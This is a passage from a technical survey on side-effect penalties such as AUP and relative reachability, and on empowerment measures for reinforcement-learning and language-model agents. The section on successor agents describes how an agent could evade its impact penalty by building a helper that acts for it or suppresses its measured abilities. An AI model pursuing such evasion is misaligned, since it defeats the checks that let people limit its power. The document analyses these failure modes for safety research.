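|---|---|---|
| Build, with few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about equal |
| Build, with more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |

The result for the last task is the most impressive, because the world in that task changes on its own. A cruder penalty, applied to every cell that differed from its starting state, did well on side effects in the three static tasks. In the last task, though, the agent trained with it wandered and usually earned nothing.

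Turner and colleagues couldn't fully explain their success. In the small grid worlds, more spare goals had made agents safer, but in SafeLife, agents with four or eight did worse than agents with one. They also tested the agents on their training levels. In separate runs with a new level for every episode, side effects tended to rise, although every version of AUP still caused fewer than the agent without a penalty. When the penalty weight was too large, the agent stopped moving.

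### Work in 2025 and 2026

Recent research mostly borrows parts of these penalties. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline and counts only harmful changes. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025), which trains agents to control one feature of their surroundings at a time, uses the starting state as its baseline and subtracts reward for every other feature that differs from it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of AUP but replaces the spare goals with scores from a panel of overseers and adjusts the penalty's weight as mistakes occur.

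*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives AUP a smaller role. Its agent has five objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping its off switch usable, telling the truth, preserving its ability to pursue auxiliary goals, and doing its task. AUP supplies the fourth. Because the agent may not know the true state of the world, the AUP penalty compares its expectations before and after an action. The design relies much less on this penalty to keep the agent from resisting correction, since higher-ranked objectives already give it reasons not to.

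Newer work also finds that too heavy a penalty stops an agent from acting. *RLVP* (2026) reports that agents trained on a penalty with no task reward did not complete the task in any run, and calls this the "inaction trap".

Most studies of agents built on language models test for side effects but don't train against them. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) is an exception, and trains models on examples of what not to do. None of its models learned to ask the user when it was unclear which contact an instruction meant. Another approach is to give a model written rules, such as those in *SIGMA* (2026) to avoid irreversible actions and to avoid acquiring more resources or influence than its task needs. These two rules roughly correspond to the two halves of AUP's absolute change, but the model has to judge how much its task needs.

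*Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) extends the idea to actions that seem harmless. In its test worlds, reading something can prevent the agent from making a change it needs to make later. In other tests of tool use, an unnecessary read wastes a step at worst.

### The choice of spare goals

If the household robot's only spare goal were sweeping the floor, it would receive no penalty for taking the trolley's motor. Relative reachability avoids having to choose goals by including every state, but it then gives a state that differs only in where the dust lies as much weight as one with an intact vase. It also requires computing the distance between every pair of states, which is impractical in a large world.

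Turner and colleagues reply that the ability to attain one goal usually goes along with the ability to attain others. A person who goes hiking is further from the airport, so anything they wanted to do there becomes harder. In the crate test, five random spare goals were enough to stop the agent from pushing the crate into the corner, though none was specifically about crates.

The reply is convincing for changes that affect nearly everything an agent might do, such as being switched off or gaining a master key. It is weaker for the loss of a family photograph, which affects very few goals. Random spare goals are therefore better at restraining an agent's power than at protecting particular things that people care about. To protect those things, designers need to choose the goals. Turner and colleagues suggest training an agent on several useful jobs first and keeping those as its spare goals.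 Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning from people which states deserve more weight.

### Successor agents

Both penalties measure what one agent could achieve. Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures* examines how that agent could evade them by building another agent. With the stepwise baseline, the first agent can build a successor to pursue the task, and then do nothing forever. The first agent's actions no longer differ from the baseline, so it incurs no further penalty, and the penalty does not apply to the successor.

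Changing the baseline helps only partly. If the baseline is a world in which the first agent never acted, irreversible damage by the successor reduces what the first agent can reach, so a penalty for losses still applies. A penalty for gains, which was meant to restrain power, is easier to evade. The successor can hold the first agent back, keeping the first agent's measured abilities low while the successor grows more powerful.

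One reply is that building a powerful helper is a large gain, so the first agent is penalized for it. But the penalty applies only once, and it is small if the agent could have built the helper a step later anyway, because a short comparison then shows little difference, as with the off switch. A longer simulation would increase the penalty. Nayebi proves a limit on the probability of safety violations for agents that create successors, but the proof relies on all five ranked objectives, not just the penalty.

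### Harm that removes no option

Suppose a user asks an agent to move one meeting and it moves the whole series. Somebody can move the others back, so the agent has removed almost no options, but it has still done something the user didn't allow. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) therefore defines side effects by permission. Its 201 test tasks involve email, calendars and support tickets, and each specifies what the agent may change. A program then compares the agent's changes with the permitted ones. *ClashBench* (2026) similarly tests whether an agent completes its task by interfering with other useful work on the same computer.

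Permissions cover cases that a penalty on lost options misses, but designers have to set the limits for every task, and the penalty was meant to spare them that work. It makes sense to use both, with permissions for what the designer can foresee and a penalty for the rest.

A penalty would still miss some serious harms, because both formulas measure only the agent's own abilities. Suppose the household robot changes the lock on the front door and keeps the only key. Its owner is locked out, but the robot can still enter every room and attain every spare goal as easily as before, so its penalty is close to zero.

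## Whether more influence means more ability to attain goals

When the household robot changes the lock, its owner loses both influence over what happens in the house and the ability to attain most goals there. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that a high enough ability to attain goals guarantees some influence, but influence does not guarantee any ability to attain goals. If the two always went together, designers could measure a person's influence with channel capacity and never have to write a list of goals. The proof connects influence and the ability to attain goals through a third quantity, goal revelation.

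### Goal revelation

Suppose a person has one of four goals, and an observer considers all four equally likely. The observer starts with log₂ 4, or 2 bits, of uncertainty. Goal revelation is the number of bits that the course of events tells the observer about the goal, on average:

Rev = I(G; ξ) = H(G) − H(G | ξ)

G is the goal and ξ (xi) is the sequence of states over a fixed number of steps. Revelation is 2 bits if the person goes to a different room for each goal, and zero if they behave the same way whatever their goal.

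Revelation also falls when some goals lead to the same behaviour. If one customer orders tea for its taste and another for its warmth, nobody watching can tell which is which. If a hundred goals lead to only two kinds of behaviour, that behaviour can reveal at most 1 bit about the goal. Noise also lowers revelation, because different behaviour may then produce the same events. The definition of revelation does not depend on whether the person gets what they want.

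### From attainment to empowerment

The proof puts four quantities in order:

floor from attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information from actions to events ≤ empowerment

Here, the person can react to what they see, and empowerment counts the whole sequence of states instead of only the last one. It is never smaller than in the 2005 version.

The last step follows from the definition. Empowerment is the largest directed information that any way of behaving could produce, and what the person actually does to pursue their goals is one of those ways.

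The middle step comes from the information theorist James Massey, who studied channels with feedback, where the sender sees what has arrived before choosing the next symbol. Here the goal is the message and the actions are the symbols. Events depend on the goal only through the person's actions, so they can't carry more information about the goal than the directed information from actions to events. Mutual information can't replace directed information here because it also counts the effect of events on actions. In an example adapted from *Directed Information* (Tsur, Sabag and colleagues, 2026), a spectator calls out the result of each of nine coin tosses just after the coin lands. The calls and the tosses share 9 bits of mutual information, but the directed information from calls to tosses is zero, and so is the spectator's empowerment over the coin.

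The first step uses Fano's inequality, which links how often a guess is wrong to how much the guesser knows. As *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) explains, a guesser who is rarely wrong must have nearly as much information as there was uncertainty to begin with. Imagine an observer who always guesses that the person wanted whatever they got. If people usually attain their goals, this guess is usually right, so events must reveal a good deal. For N equally likely goals and a guess that is wrong with probability e,

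floor = log₂ N − h(e) − e · log₂(N − 1)

Here h(e) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right, and the last term covers which of the other goals it was if the guess is wrong. These are the floors for four goals:

| Average chance of attaining the goal | Floor |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2 bits |
| 90% | 1.37 bits |
| 75% | 0.79 bits |
| 50% | 0.21 bits |
| 25% or less | 0 bits |

An observer could be right 25% of the time by guessing at random, so attaining goals at that rate does not guarantee any influence. The argument also requires that no course of events satisfies two goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues ensure this by counting only the first goal a person reaches.

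The floor can be computed from individual power (I), Heitzig and Potham's measure of attainment, by setting e to 1 − 2ᴵ/N. With an exponent of 1 and no discounting, 2ᴵ/N is the average chance of success. For the light switch that fails 10% of the time, this gives a floor of 0.53 bits, which equals the channel capacity, so all four quantities in the chain are equal. With the recommended exponent of 2, the floor drops to 0.30 bits.

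Although the floor has to stay below empowerment, individual power itself can be higher. For the same switch and an exponent of 1, it is log₂ 1.8, or 0.85 bits. Heitzig and Potham prove that individual power is at least as high as empowerment when a rational person makes a single choice, every outcome is a goal and the exponent is 1.

### Seven switches and four rooms

If a person has one of four possible goals, they can reveal at most 2 bits about which one it is, however much control they have. Control beyond 2 bits is spare, but an assistant that maximised the person's empowerment would have as much reason to add it as to add useful control.

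Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case where greater influence does not help a person attain their goal. The person stands in a hall with four doors and a board of seven switches, and wants to be in one of the four rooms. An assistant can make either the switches or the doors work, but not both. The person has three steps, and at each step can flip a switch, try a door or wait.

If the switches work, the person has eight distinguishable moves at each step (seven flips and doing nothing), which gives 8³ = 512 possible courses of events, or 9 bits. If the doors work, the person can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps and then stays there, or can remain in the hall throughout. This gives 13 courses of events, or about 3.70 bits.

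| What works | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of attaining each goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0% |
| Doors | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 100% |

When only the switches work, someone who wants to enter a room tries its door, but it doesn't open, so nothing changes whichever room they want. They could use the switches to signal their choice, but they would still be in the hall.

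The result also holds under the 2005 definition, which counts only final states. The person could leave the board in any of 64 patterns, for 6 bits, or end up in any of five places, for 2.32 bits. When whole sequences count, adding switches or steps widens the gap without limit. The example is artificial, but real surroundings also contain far more detail than people care about. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that people want a clean room and don't mind where each particle of dust lies.

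### Two goals swapped

Revelation can also be high when nobody attains anything. Suppose a drinks machine has one button for tea and one for coffee. It serves the right drink 90% of the time and otherwise produces an empty cup. A drink reveals which one the customer wanted and an empty cup reveals nothing, so revelation is 0.9 bits.

Suppose a technician connects the buttons the wrong way round. An observer who knows this can still work out that a customer holding coffee wanted tea, so revelation is still 0.9 bits. The machine's channel capacity is also still 0.9 bits. But the chance of attaining either goal has fallen from 90% to zero, and the floor has fallen from 0.53 bits to zero. The same argument applies to any number of goals, because revelation depends on how distinguishable the results are, not on which result goes with which goal.

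The proof assumes that customers' behaviour stays the same, but real customers would soon learn to press the other button. The harm a swap does therefore depends on how easily people adapt. In *First Contact*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) trained interfaces to maximise the information between users' commands and the resulting changes on screen. Twelve people used a mouse whose movements the interface rotated by some angle. Training tended to settle on either no rotation or a half-turn, which people found easy to reverse in their heads.

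Scrambling a keyboard's keys makes it harder to get used to, but does not change the amount of information passing from keypress to character, because each key still produces its own character. Reddy and colleagues therefore also rewarded the interface when users' commands depended closely on the current situation, assuming that confused users give more random commands. Measuring how well users attain their goals would detect the scrambling without that assumption, but would require a model of how people type on such a keyboard.

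### How often the measures agree

Reddy and colleagues also tested their score on more than 540,000 time steps of data from earlier studies, in which people typed by eye gaze, controlled a simulated robot arm or landed a spacecraft in a video game. The score predicted success at the task in four of five cases, with an average rank correlation of 0.43 (1 would mean that both ranked the interfaces identically). In one set of landing data, the correlation was at first strongly negative, because the assistant ignored many commands that would have crashed the craft, which gave users less influence over the next moment but more over the landing. The correlation became positive once the researchers measured information about the end of the game, up to 1,000 steps later. They chose this longer horizon after seeing the problem, so the result is better evidence that the horizon matters than that the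 score predicts success. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) reports a strong correlation between estimated empowerment and task performance in text games, web browsing and tool use.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared their measures in 1,000 random environments of 50 states each. In every state, a person chooses one of eight actions, and each action has its own random probabilities of leading to each of five outcomes. All five outcomes are goals, and the person always takes the action most likely to bring about the one they want. The inequalities held in all 50,000 states. Empowerment averaged 0.59 bits, revelation 0.50 and the floor 0.27.

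| Measures compared | Pairs of states ranked in the same order | Environments where the best state is the same |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and revelation | 88% | 57.8% |
| Revelation and floor | 81% | 41.8% |

In this simulation the floor ranks states exactly as individual power does, so the second row also compares revelation with attainment. Two random picks from 50 states would agree only 2% of the time, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues understate the agreement on the best state when they liken it to a coin flip. The disagreements were also mostly small. On average, the state with the highest floor had more revelation than about 96% of states.

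They call the set-up favourable to agreement because it excludes both earlier problems. Every outcome is a goal, so no switch is useless, and each action has the effect the person expects, so nothing is swapped. Adding either problem can reduce the agreement to zero. Agreement also fell as the numbers of actions and outcomes grew.

The measures can disagree even without useless switches or swaps. The earlier choice between two coins, whose four faces lead to four goals, gives 1 bit of empowerment. So does a choice between two buttons that each reliably bring about a different one of those goals. Individual power with an exponent of 2 is higher with the buttons, but revelation is higher with the coins (1 bit against 0.81) if someone who wants either of the other two goals presses the first button.

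### A floor from usage logs

The floor from Fano's inequality depends on how well a person would do if they pursued each goal on the list, which no log of real use can show. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore derive a second floor from two rates that a log can supply:

Rev ≥ p · log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) · log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Here p is how often users reach the goal they pursue, and q is how often they would reach a goal by chance. Goals may overlap, so q is the average number of goals that a session satisfies, divided by the number of goals on the list. The formula compares real sessions with sessions paired with goals at random, and uses only whether each session satisfies its goal. Ignoring everything else can only make the two look more alike, so the result can't exceed the true revelation.

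Suppose an assistant's users have eight possible goals and an average session satisfies two of them, so that q is 25%.

| Users who reach their goal | Floor |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.96 bits |
| 50% | 0.21 bits |
| 25% | 0 bits |
| 0% | 0.42 bits |

The last row is the swapped drinks machine from earlier. When an assistant always gives people something other than what they want, its choices still reveal a lot about their goals. Anyone who uses this floor must therefore also check that p is higher than q.

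To apply the formula, an operator would have to divide the log into sessions in which the user's goal doesn't change, and label each session with the goals it satisfied and the goal the user was pursuing. A program could check whether some goals were satisfied, for example by checking whether a booking exists at the end. The operator would have to ask users which goal they were pursuing, or infer it.

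The formula also assumes that users pursue every goal equally often. Suppose nine in ten users want a refund, and the assistant simply gives everyone a refund. Then p is 90% and q is one in eight, which gives a floor of 2.25 bits, even though every session is identical and so carries no information about the user's goal. The operator can correct this by pairing each session with the goal of a randomly chosen user. This raises q to 90% and lowers the floor to zero, and the proof still holds.

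Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest using the floor to monitor how much power people keep as they hand more tasks to AI systems. They warn against training a system on it, because this would corrupt the measurement. A simpler problem is that people stop asking for things an assistant can't do. Fewer failed attempts then appear in the log, so p rises even though nobody has gained any ability.

### What depends on the list of goals

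The inequalities imply that attaining many different goals requires influence. If a person has four equally likely goals and 0.5 bits of empowerment, their average chance of success is at most about 65%. With no empowerment, it is at most 25%. Low empowerment is therefore a reliable sign that someone can't attain a wide range of goals, though someone with high empowerment may also be unable to.

This favours measures that refer to goals, but the switches are useless only because no listed goal involves them. If a designer instead counts every possible final state as a goal, the person can attain 64 goals with the switches and five with the doors. Individual power is then 6 bits with the switches and 2.32 bits with the doors, so an assistant that maximised it would make the switches work too.

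Supporters of channel capacity can make the opposite correction by choosing which sensor readings count. If only the person's location counts, the switches provide zero bits and the doors still provide 3.70 bits. Either measure requires someone to decide that the rooms matter and the switches don't.

No choice of sensors helps with the swapped buttons, because the customer does control which drink comes out. A measure of attainment has an advantage here because it accounts for what people do when they want tea. But its accuracy depends on the model of the person, as it does with the light switch that works in reverse.

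## What artificial agents do when rewarded for empowerment

An agent that learns from rewards can use empowerment as its reward, so nobody has to write a list of goals. It then has to estimate its empowerment in every situation it meets. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm doesn't work for an agent with a camera, because it has to go through every possible state, and even a black-and-white picture of 20 by 20 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible forms. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained a neural network to predict an agent's actions from their result. If the predictions are accurate, the actions must have affected the result.

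### Guessing the actions from the result

The mutual information between a sequence of actions a and the state s′ that follows it is

I(a; s′) = H(a) − H(a | s′)

with everything conditional on the agent's present state. The agent knows H(a), because it chooses its own actions. But H(a | s′) depends on p(a | s′), the true probability of each sequence given the result, which the agent doesn't know. Mohamed and Rezende substitute q(a | s′), the guess of a neural network that acts as a *decoder*. A forecaster with the wrong probabilities is more surprised on average than one with the right ones, so

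H(a | s′) ≤ −E[log₂ q(a | s′)]

and therefore

I(a; s′) ≥ E[log₂ q(a | s′) − log₂ ω(a)]

Here ω(a) is the probability that the agent picks the sequence. The right-hand side is a *variational lower bound*. It is variational because it replaces unknown probabilities with ones that training can adjust, and a lower bound because it never exceeds the true mutual information. Later methods use the expression in square brackets, which scores a single attempt, directly as a reward.

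Consider the door that stays shut if the agent waits and opens half the time if the agent pushes, and suppose the agent chooses each action equally often. A perfect decoder assigns a probability of 1 to pushing when the door is open, and 2/3 to waiting when it is shut. A decoder early in training may have had no examples of an open door. Suppose it assigns a probability of 90% to waiting when the door is shut, and 50% to each action when it is open.

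| What happens | How often | Score, perfect decoder | Score, early decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits, door shut | 50% | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| Pushes, door shut | 25% | −0.58 | −2.32 |
| Pushes, door opens | 25% | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.31 bits | −0.16 bits |

The perfect decoder gives the exact mutual information. The early decoder gives a negative number, although mutual information cannot be negative, and it gives the agent no reward for opening the door.

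Training alternates between two steps. In the first, the agent records where it started, what it did and where it ended up, and the decoder learns to give higher probability to the actions the agent took. In the second, the agent shifts its choices towards action sequences to which the decoder gives high probability. With a perfect decoder, these steps amount to the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. Another network learns to estimate empowerment from any picture, and the computation required grows in proportion to the length of the action sequence instead of exponentially.

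### Rooms, lava and a predator

Mohamed and Rezende first checked their estimates of empowerment against exact values in rooms with at most 400 states. With two rooms, the correlation was 1.00 and the R² was 0.90, so the estimates ranked the cells almost perfectly but differed somewhat in size from the exact values. An agent choosing where to go relies on the ranking. Empowerment was highest at the centre of a large room, at the crossing of a cross-shaped room, and near the doors when there were two rooms.

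They then tried environments too large for the exact method, without telling the agents what was harmful or useful. The agent saw only pixels, looked five steps ahead, and took the action that led to the highest expected empowerment. In a maze filling with lava, it walled itself off with bricks. When a locked door separated two rooms, empowerment was highest around the key until the agent picked it up, and then highest near the door. In a physics simulation, an agent learned to escape a predator that moved it to a random place whenever it caught the agent.

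Agents that seek empowerment have balanced poles with no reward for doing so. Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, list a pendulum, a bicycle and a marine vehicle among the things that agents have kept upright by seeking empowerment alone. They say the state with the most empowerment is the one a designer would choose "in unexpectedly many cases", but not in general. Falling over, getting caught and drowning in lava all reduce an agent's control, so avoiding them preserves empowerment and helps with almost any task. Success at avoiding them is weaker evidence about tasks that require an agent to give up control.

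Kumar (2018), in *Empowerment-driven Exploration using Mutual Information Estimation*, applied the idea to Montezuma's Revenge, the game in which the learning algorithm DQN never left the first room. Kumar trained a network to tell real pairs of actions and results from mismatched ones, used its output to estimate mutual information, and added this estimate to the game's reward. The agent then consistently left the first room and collected rewards, while DQN alone earned nothing. The comparison shows that the extra reward helped, but not that empowerment was the reason, because Kumar did not compare it with other exploration bonuses.

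### Skills in place of action sequences

Mohamed and Rezende's agent scores sequences that it would carry out without looking, which underrates its control wherever chance plays a part. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, therefore replaced the sequence with what many researchers now call a *skill*. A skill starts out as an arbitrary label, such as a number from 1 to 8. The agent draws a label and follows a policy that depends on it, reacting to events along the way. At the end, a decoder guesses the label from the first and last states. The reward is

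r = log₂ q(skill | first state, last state) − log₂ p(skill)

where p(skill) is the probability of drawing that label. If eight equally likely skills lead to eight different places, the decoder is always right and the reward is log₂ 1 − log₂ ⅛, or 3 bits. If they lead to only four places, two skills to each, the decoder can give the right label a probability of only ½, and the reward falls to 2 bits. On average the reward is the logarithm of the number of skills that an observer could tell apart. Training increases this number by turning small accidental differences between skills into large ones.

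The best-known method of this kind is *Diversity Is All You Need*, or DIAYN, published by Eysenbach and colleagues in 2018. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from September 2026, writes what it maximises as

H(Z) − H(Z | S) + H(A | S, Z)

Z is the skill, S is a state the agent visits and A is its action. The first term is constant because the skill probabilities are fixed. The second rewards skills that an observer could recognise from any single state the agent visits. The third rewards the agent for acting as randomly as it can while the skill stays recognisable.

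Fixing the probabilities of the skills makes learning easier, but it gives up much of the original idea because it removes the maximum that defines capacity. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022) credits methods with fixed probabilities with relative success on difficult control tasks, but objects that the probabilities don't depend on where the agent is. The agent therefore never learns which skill suits which situation, or how to combine several skills into a longer plan.

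A fixed number of skills also limits the reward. Belikov gives the example of an agent with eight skills at the centre of a large disc. If each skill takes one step in a different direction, a decoder can already identify the skill from the agent's exact position. The reward is then 3 bits, and walking to the edge of the disc would earn nothing more. Belikov also mentions robots that merely wave their arms in eight recognisable patterns. DIAYN can also discourage useful skills. A robot can get a spoon into a mug by picking up the spoon or by scooping it up with the mug. Both methods end in the same state, and DIAYN penalises this because the skill can't be identified from that state.

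### When the decoder misleads the agent

The early decoder in the door example gave the agent no credit for opening the door, and the same happens whenever an agent enters unfamiliar territory. In a room it knows well, an agent with eight recognisable skills earns 3 bits. In a new corridor, a decoder that spreads its guess evenly gives it 0 bits, and one that gives the right skill a probability of only 1% gives it −3.6 bits. The agent therefore has a reason to go back to the room. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* describes this as the main problem that Gregor and colleagues reported. The problem goes away once the decoder has learned about the corridor, but that requires the agent to go there.

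Randomness in the environment causes a different kind of error. Gregor and colleagues also had a version of their method without labels, in which the agent's choices as it acts define the skill. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) shows that randomness biases this version's reward, so training settles on inferior behaviour.

Belikov explains a related difficulty with a robot that watches a dealer turn over red and black cards, waving left for red and right for black. After ten cards, a decoder can work out all ten movements from the pile on the table, so it scores 10 bits, although the robot has influenced nothing. Subtracting the probability of each movement given the card the robot had just seen removes this false credit and brings the score down to zero. But if the dealer takes each card away, the corrected score is −1 bit per card, while the robot's true influence is still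 zero, so the corrected score is no longer a mutual information. Another flaw is that a robot with a notebook gets the highest corrected score by filling it with random symbols.

### The current policy and the true maximum

What Ji and colleagues call effective empowerment, the control that an agent's present behaviour exerts, Belikov calls *on-policy empowerment*. It lies between the average reward and the true maximum:

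average reward ≤ on-policy empowerment ≤ empowerment

The first gap closes as the decoder improves, and the second closes as the policy comes to use all the available control. Belikov points out that training can change only how much control the agent uses and which states it visits. It can't change a state's empowerment, which depends on the surroundings and the available actions.

An agent rewarded for on-policy empowerment may stay at a panel of buttons and press them at random forever. Belikov calls this "camping on a toy", compares it to addictive video games, and doubts that any change to the agent would stop it.

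The proposed solution is to change the environment. In Belikov's planned experiments, every action uses energy, and an agent low on energy moves weakly and unpredictably. This reduces its empowerment, so it has to leave the toy and look for food, even though food is not itself rewarded. Other agents might also help by disturbing the toy, but they can become toys themselves. If one agent picks any of 16 messages at random and the other always gives a matching reply, each exchange provides 4 bits of empowerment but achieves nothing. The energy proposal is plausible, since hunger does interrupt play in animals, but it requires the designer to arrange the world so that seeking empowerment leads to useful behavior.

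Agents with a continuous range of movements can also inflate the reward by making larger ones. If random noise blurs the result of each movement, doubling the typical movement size adds nearly 1 bit to the reward once movements are large compared with the noise. Designers therefore have to limit the size of the movements.

Belikov also gives an example of what a short horizon misses. An agent makes two choices, each 0 or 1, and sees nothing until the end, when a display shows 1 if the choices differed and 0 if they matched. If it chooses at random each time, neither choice alone gives any information about the display, so a reward for one-step influence is zero both times. Together the choices determine the display, so two-step empowerment is 1 bit. Longer horizons help, but in a video game that runs at 30 frames a second, even five steps last only a sixth of a second. Belikov suggests measuring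 empowerment over high-level actions such as "attack" or "build", each lasting many steps, and over a compressed description of the situation. How to learn such a description is an open problem.

### Staying in the comfort zone

Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, tested how well empowerment works for an agent that doesn't yet know its surroundings. Their grid world contained walls, deadly lava and slippery ice, and the agent started in a corner with a narrow exit. They compared one-step empowerment with rewards for novelty and for *information gain*, which is high when an observation improves the agent's model of the world.

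The first agent kept a table of how often each action had led to each result. When rewarded for information gain, it discovered the most in 10,000 steps, but it often slipped on the ice and died in the lava. When rewarded for empowerment, it stayed where it started and never died. For any cell the agent had never visited, its model predicted the same spread of results for every action, so the agent calculated that it would have no control there. It therefore avoided these cells and never learned what its actions would do in them. Salge and colleagues had already warned that uncertainty in a model lowers the empowerment an agent calculates from it. They suggested that an agent might explore if it also predicted how learning would improve its model.

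The second agent, Dreamer, learned its own model of the world from pixels. With empowerment alone, it explored the whole starting room but never got through the exit, even after a million steps. Adding information gain to empowerment solved much of the problem for the agent with the table, which explored most of the grid and avoided the ice once it had learned that it couldn't control what happened there. The benefit was smaller for Dreamer.

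Mantiuk and colleagues then trained Dreamer in four simpler worlds and tested it on tasks in new ones. Where everything was predictable, agents trained on empowerment settled into a "comfort zone" far from walls and lava, and did worse than those trained on novelty or information gain. Where obstacles moved at random, the empowerment agents kept moving to stay in control and did better than the others, while agents trained on information gain watched the unpredictable obstacles. This suggests empowerment is more useful as a safeguard during exploration than as a reason to explore. However, Dreamer's reward was not true empowerment, because it was calculated by assuming random actions instead of finding the maximum.

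Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agent-centric learning* that agents should seek control over their own knowledge. An agent that maximises control over a forest in the game Minecraft might build a wooden fortress. The fortress would be no use if the agent moved to a desert, but knowing how to build would still help. They define *representational empowerment* as the capacity of the channel from operations on a library of knowledge, such as combining two programs or generalising one, to the resulting library. This capacity is high when the agent can turn its library into many different libraries in predictable ways.

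Their example is an agent that learns to play melodies. It might merge its programs for going up and down the scale into one that takes a direction. A huge network that can produce any melody would score badly, because small changes to it have unpredictable effects. The idea addresses a real weakness, but choosing sensors remains a problem. A thousand trivial variations of one melody would also count as a thousand distinct results, so Zhou and colleagues first filter new programs by whether they were useful in a task.

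### Adding a task

Most designers want an agent to do something in particular and would use empowerment only to help. Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, put both into one objective. A Bellman principle defines the value of a state as the best available sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. In their version, the agent maximises the expected total of

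γᵗ · (α · R + β · log [p(a | s′, s) / π(a | s)])

over all time steps t. R is the task reward, π is the agent's policy and p is what a perfect decoder would guess. The designer chooses α, the weight on the task, and β, the weight on empowerment. With β at zero the agent only does its task, and with α at zero it only exercises and seeks control. The best policy depends on the decoder and the decoder depends on the policy, so it isn't obvious that the problem has a stable answer. Leibfried and colleagues proved that every state has exactly one optimal value and that their procedure finds it.

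To see how the weights α and β affect behavior, suppose an agent uses a perfect light switch once, and the task reward is 1 for "on" and 0 for "off". The best policy chooses "on" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−α/β)).

| α/β | Chooses "on" | Control exercised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 bit |
| 1 | 73% | 0.84 bits |
| 3 | 95% | 0.28 bits |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 0.001 bits |

With equal weights, the agent turns the light off more than a quarter of the time, only because varying its choice earns a reward. Leibfried and colleagues' second method avoids this by first learning how much empowerment each state offers, then adding that amount as a fixed bonus for being in that state. At the switch, the bonus is the same whatever the agent does, so it always chooses "on".

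Leibfried and colleagues tested both methods on simulated robots, with ten runs for each task. On three pendulum tasks, both learned faster at first than standard methods. Among the robots that had to learn a gait, the first method clearly sped up early learning for a four-legged one, and the second helped a one-legged hopper and a humanoid. Neither was consistently better than soft actor-critic, the strongest standard method. They explain that a task may give high rewards in states with little empowerment, in which case the two parts of the objective conflict. They suggest changing the weights on these parts during training, which makes sense if the main benefit comes early.

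### Empowerment within the limits of a goal

Catenacci Volpi and Polani, at the University of Hertfordshire, ask how much empowerment an agent can keep while pursuing a goal. Their *goal-directed empowerment* is the usual maximum, but it allows only those ways of choosing actions that reach a minimum level of expected task reward:

max I(a; s′), subject to E[Q(s, a)] ≥ the minimum

Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it carries out the action sequence a from state s and then acts optimally. In practice, a parameter μ replaces the minimum. Each pass of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm multiplies the probability of each sequence by an extra factor of e^(μQ), which favours sequences that serve the task. When μ is zero, the result is ordinary empowerment. As μ grows, the agent approaches the optimal policy for the task.

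In a grid of 9 × 9 cells, the agent lost 1 point for each step until it reached the goal. With μ, the weight on reward, set to zero, two-step empowerment averaged 1.93 bits, and the actions behind it reduced expected reward by 1.78 points. With μ at 128, the agent took the best route to the goal, and empowerment was close to zero in almost every cell. It was still about 0.4 bits in four cells, because several routes from them were equally good. With μ at 0.25, the agent always reached the goal but passed through open areas where it could.

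Intermediate values of μ can also stop an agent from reaching its goal. In another grid, the shortest route to the goal led through a narrow tunnel. With μ at 0.03, the agent stopped at the entrance. At 0.04 it went one cell further before stopping, and at 0.17 it reached the goal from every starting position. Catenacci Volpi and Polani compare the stopping to caution in an agent that isn't sure its goal will stay the same.

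They tested that interpretation by moving the goal to a random cell after five to eight steps. Over 10,000 simulations, an agent that took a longer, more open route around a tunnel did no worse than the optimal agent once the goal had moved, and perhaps slightly better. This is modest support, because the goal always moved in this test, and the longer route only delays the agent when the goal stays put.

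Another experiment had two goals, one behind cells with a penalty and the other behind cells where the agent often slipped. With μ at 10.2 the agent risked slipping, and with μ at 6.7 it took the penalty to stay in control. In both cases it put off choosing between the goals as long as it could. Both values are far above the 0.17 that was enough in the tunnel, so the effect of a given μ depends on the environment. The designer has to find a suitable value by trial and error, much as with the weight on a side-effect penalty.

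### Estimating the empowerment of language-model agents

Researchers can also use these estimates to evaluate an agent trained for something else. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, work begun in 2025 by Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, does this for language-model agents, which read text and act by typing commands or clicking links. Its method, EELMA, needs only a record of what the agent saw and did.

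A language model first turns each observation and action into a list of numbers. EELMA then learns two scores for how well a later observation o* fits an earlier one, o. One score takes the agent's action a into account and the other doesn't. During training, each has to pick the true later observation out of a line-up that includes observations from other runs. The estimate is

average of [score(o, a, o*) − score(o, o*)]

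An action mattered if knowing it makes a later observation much easier to recognise. That observation comes a random number of steps ahead, with nearer steps more likely. The result estimates effective empowerment, but it isn't a strict lower bound, because each score has its own error and the errors may not cancel. Some estimates are therefore negative.

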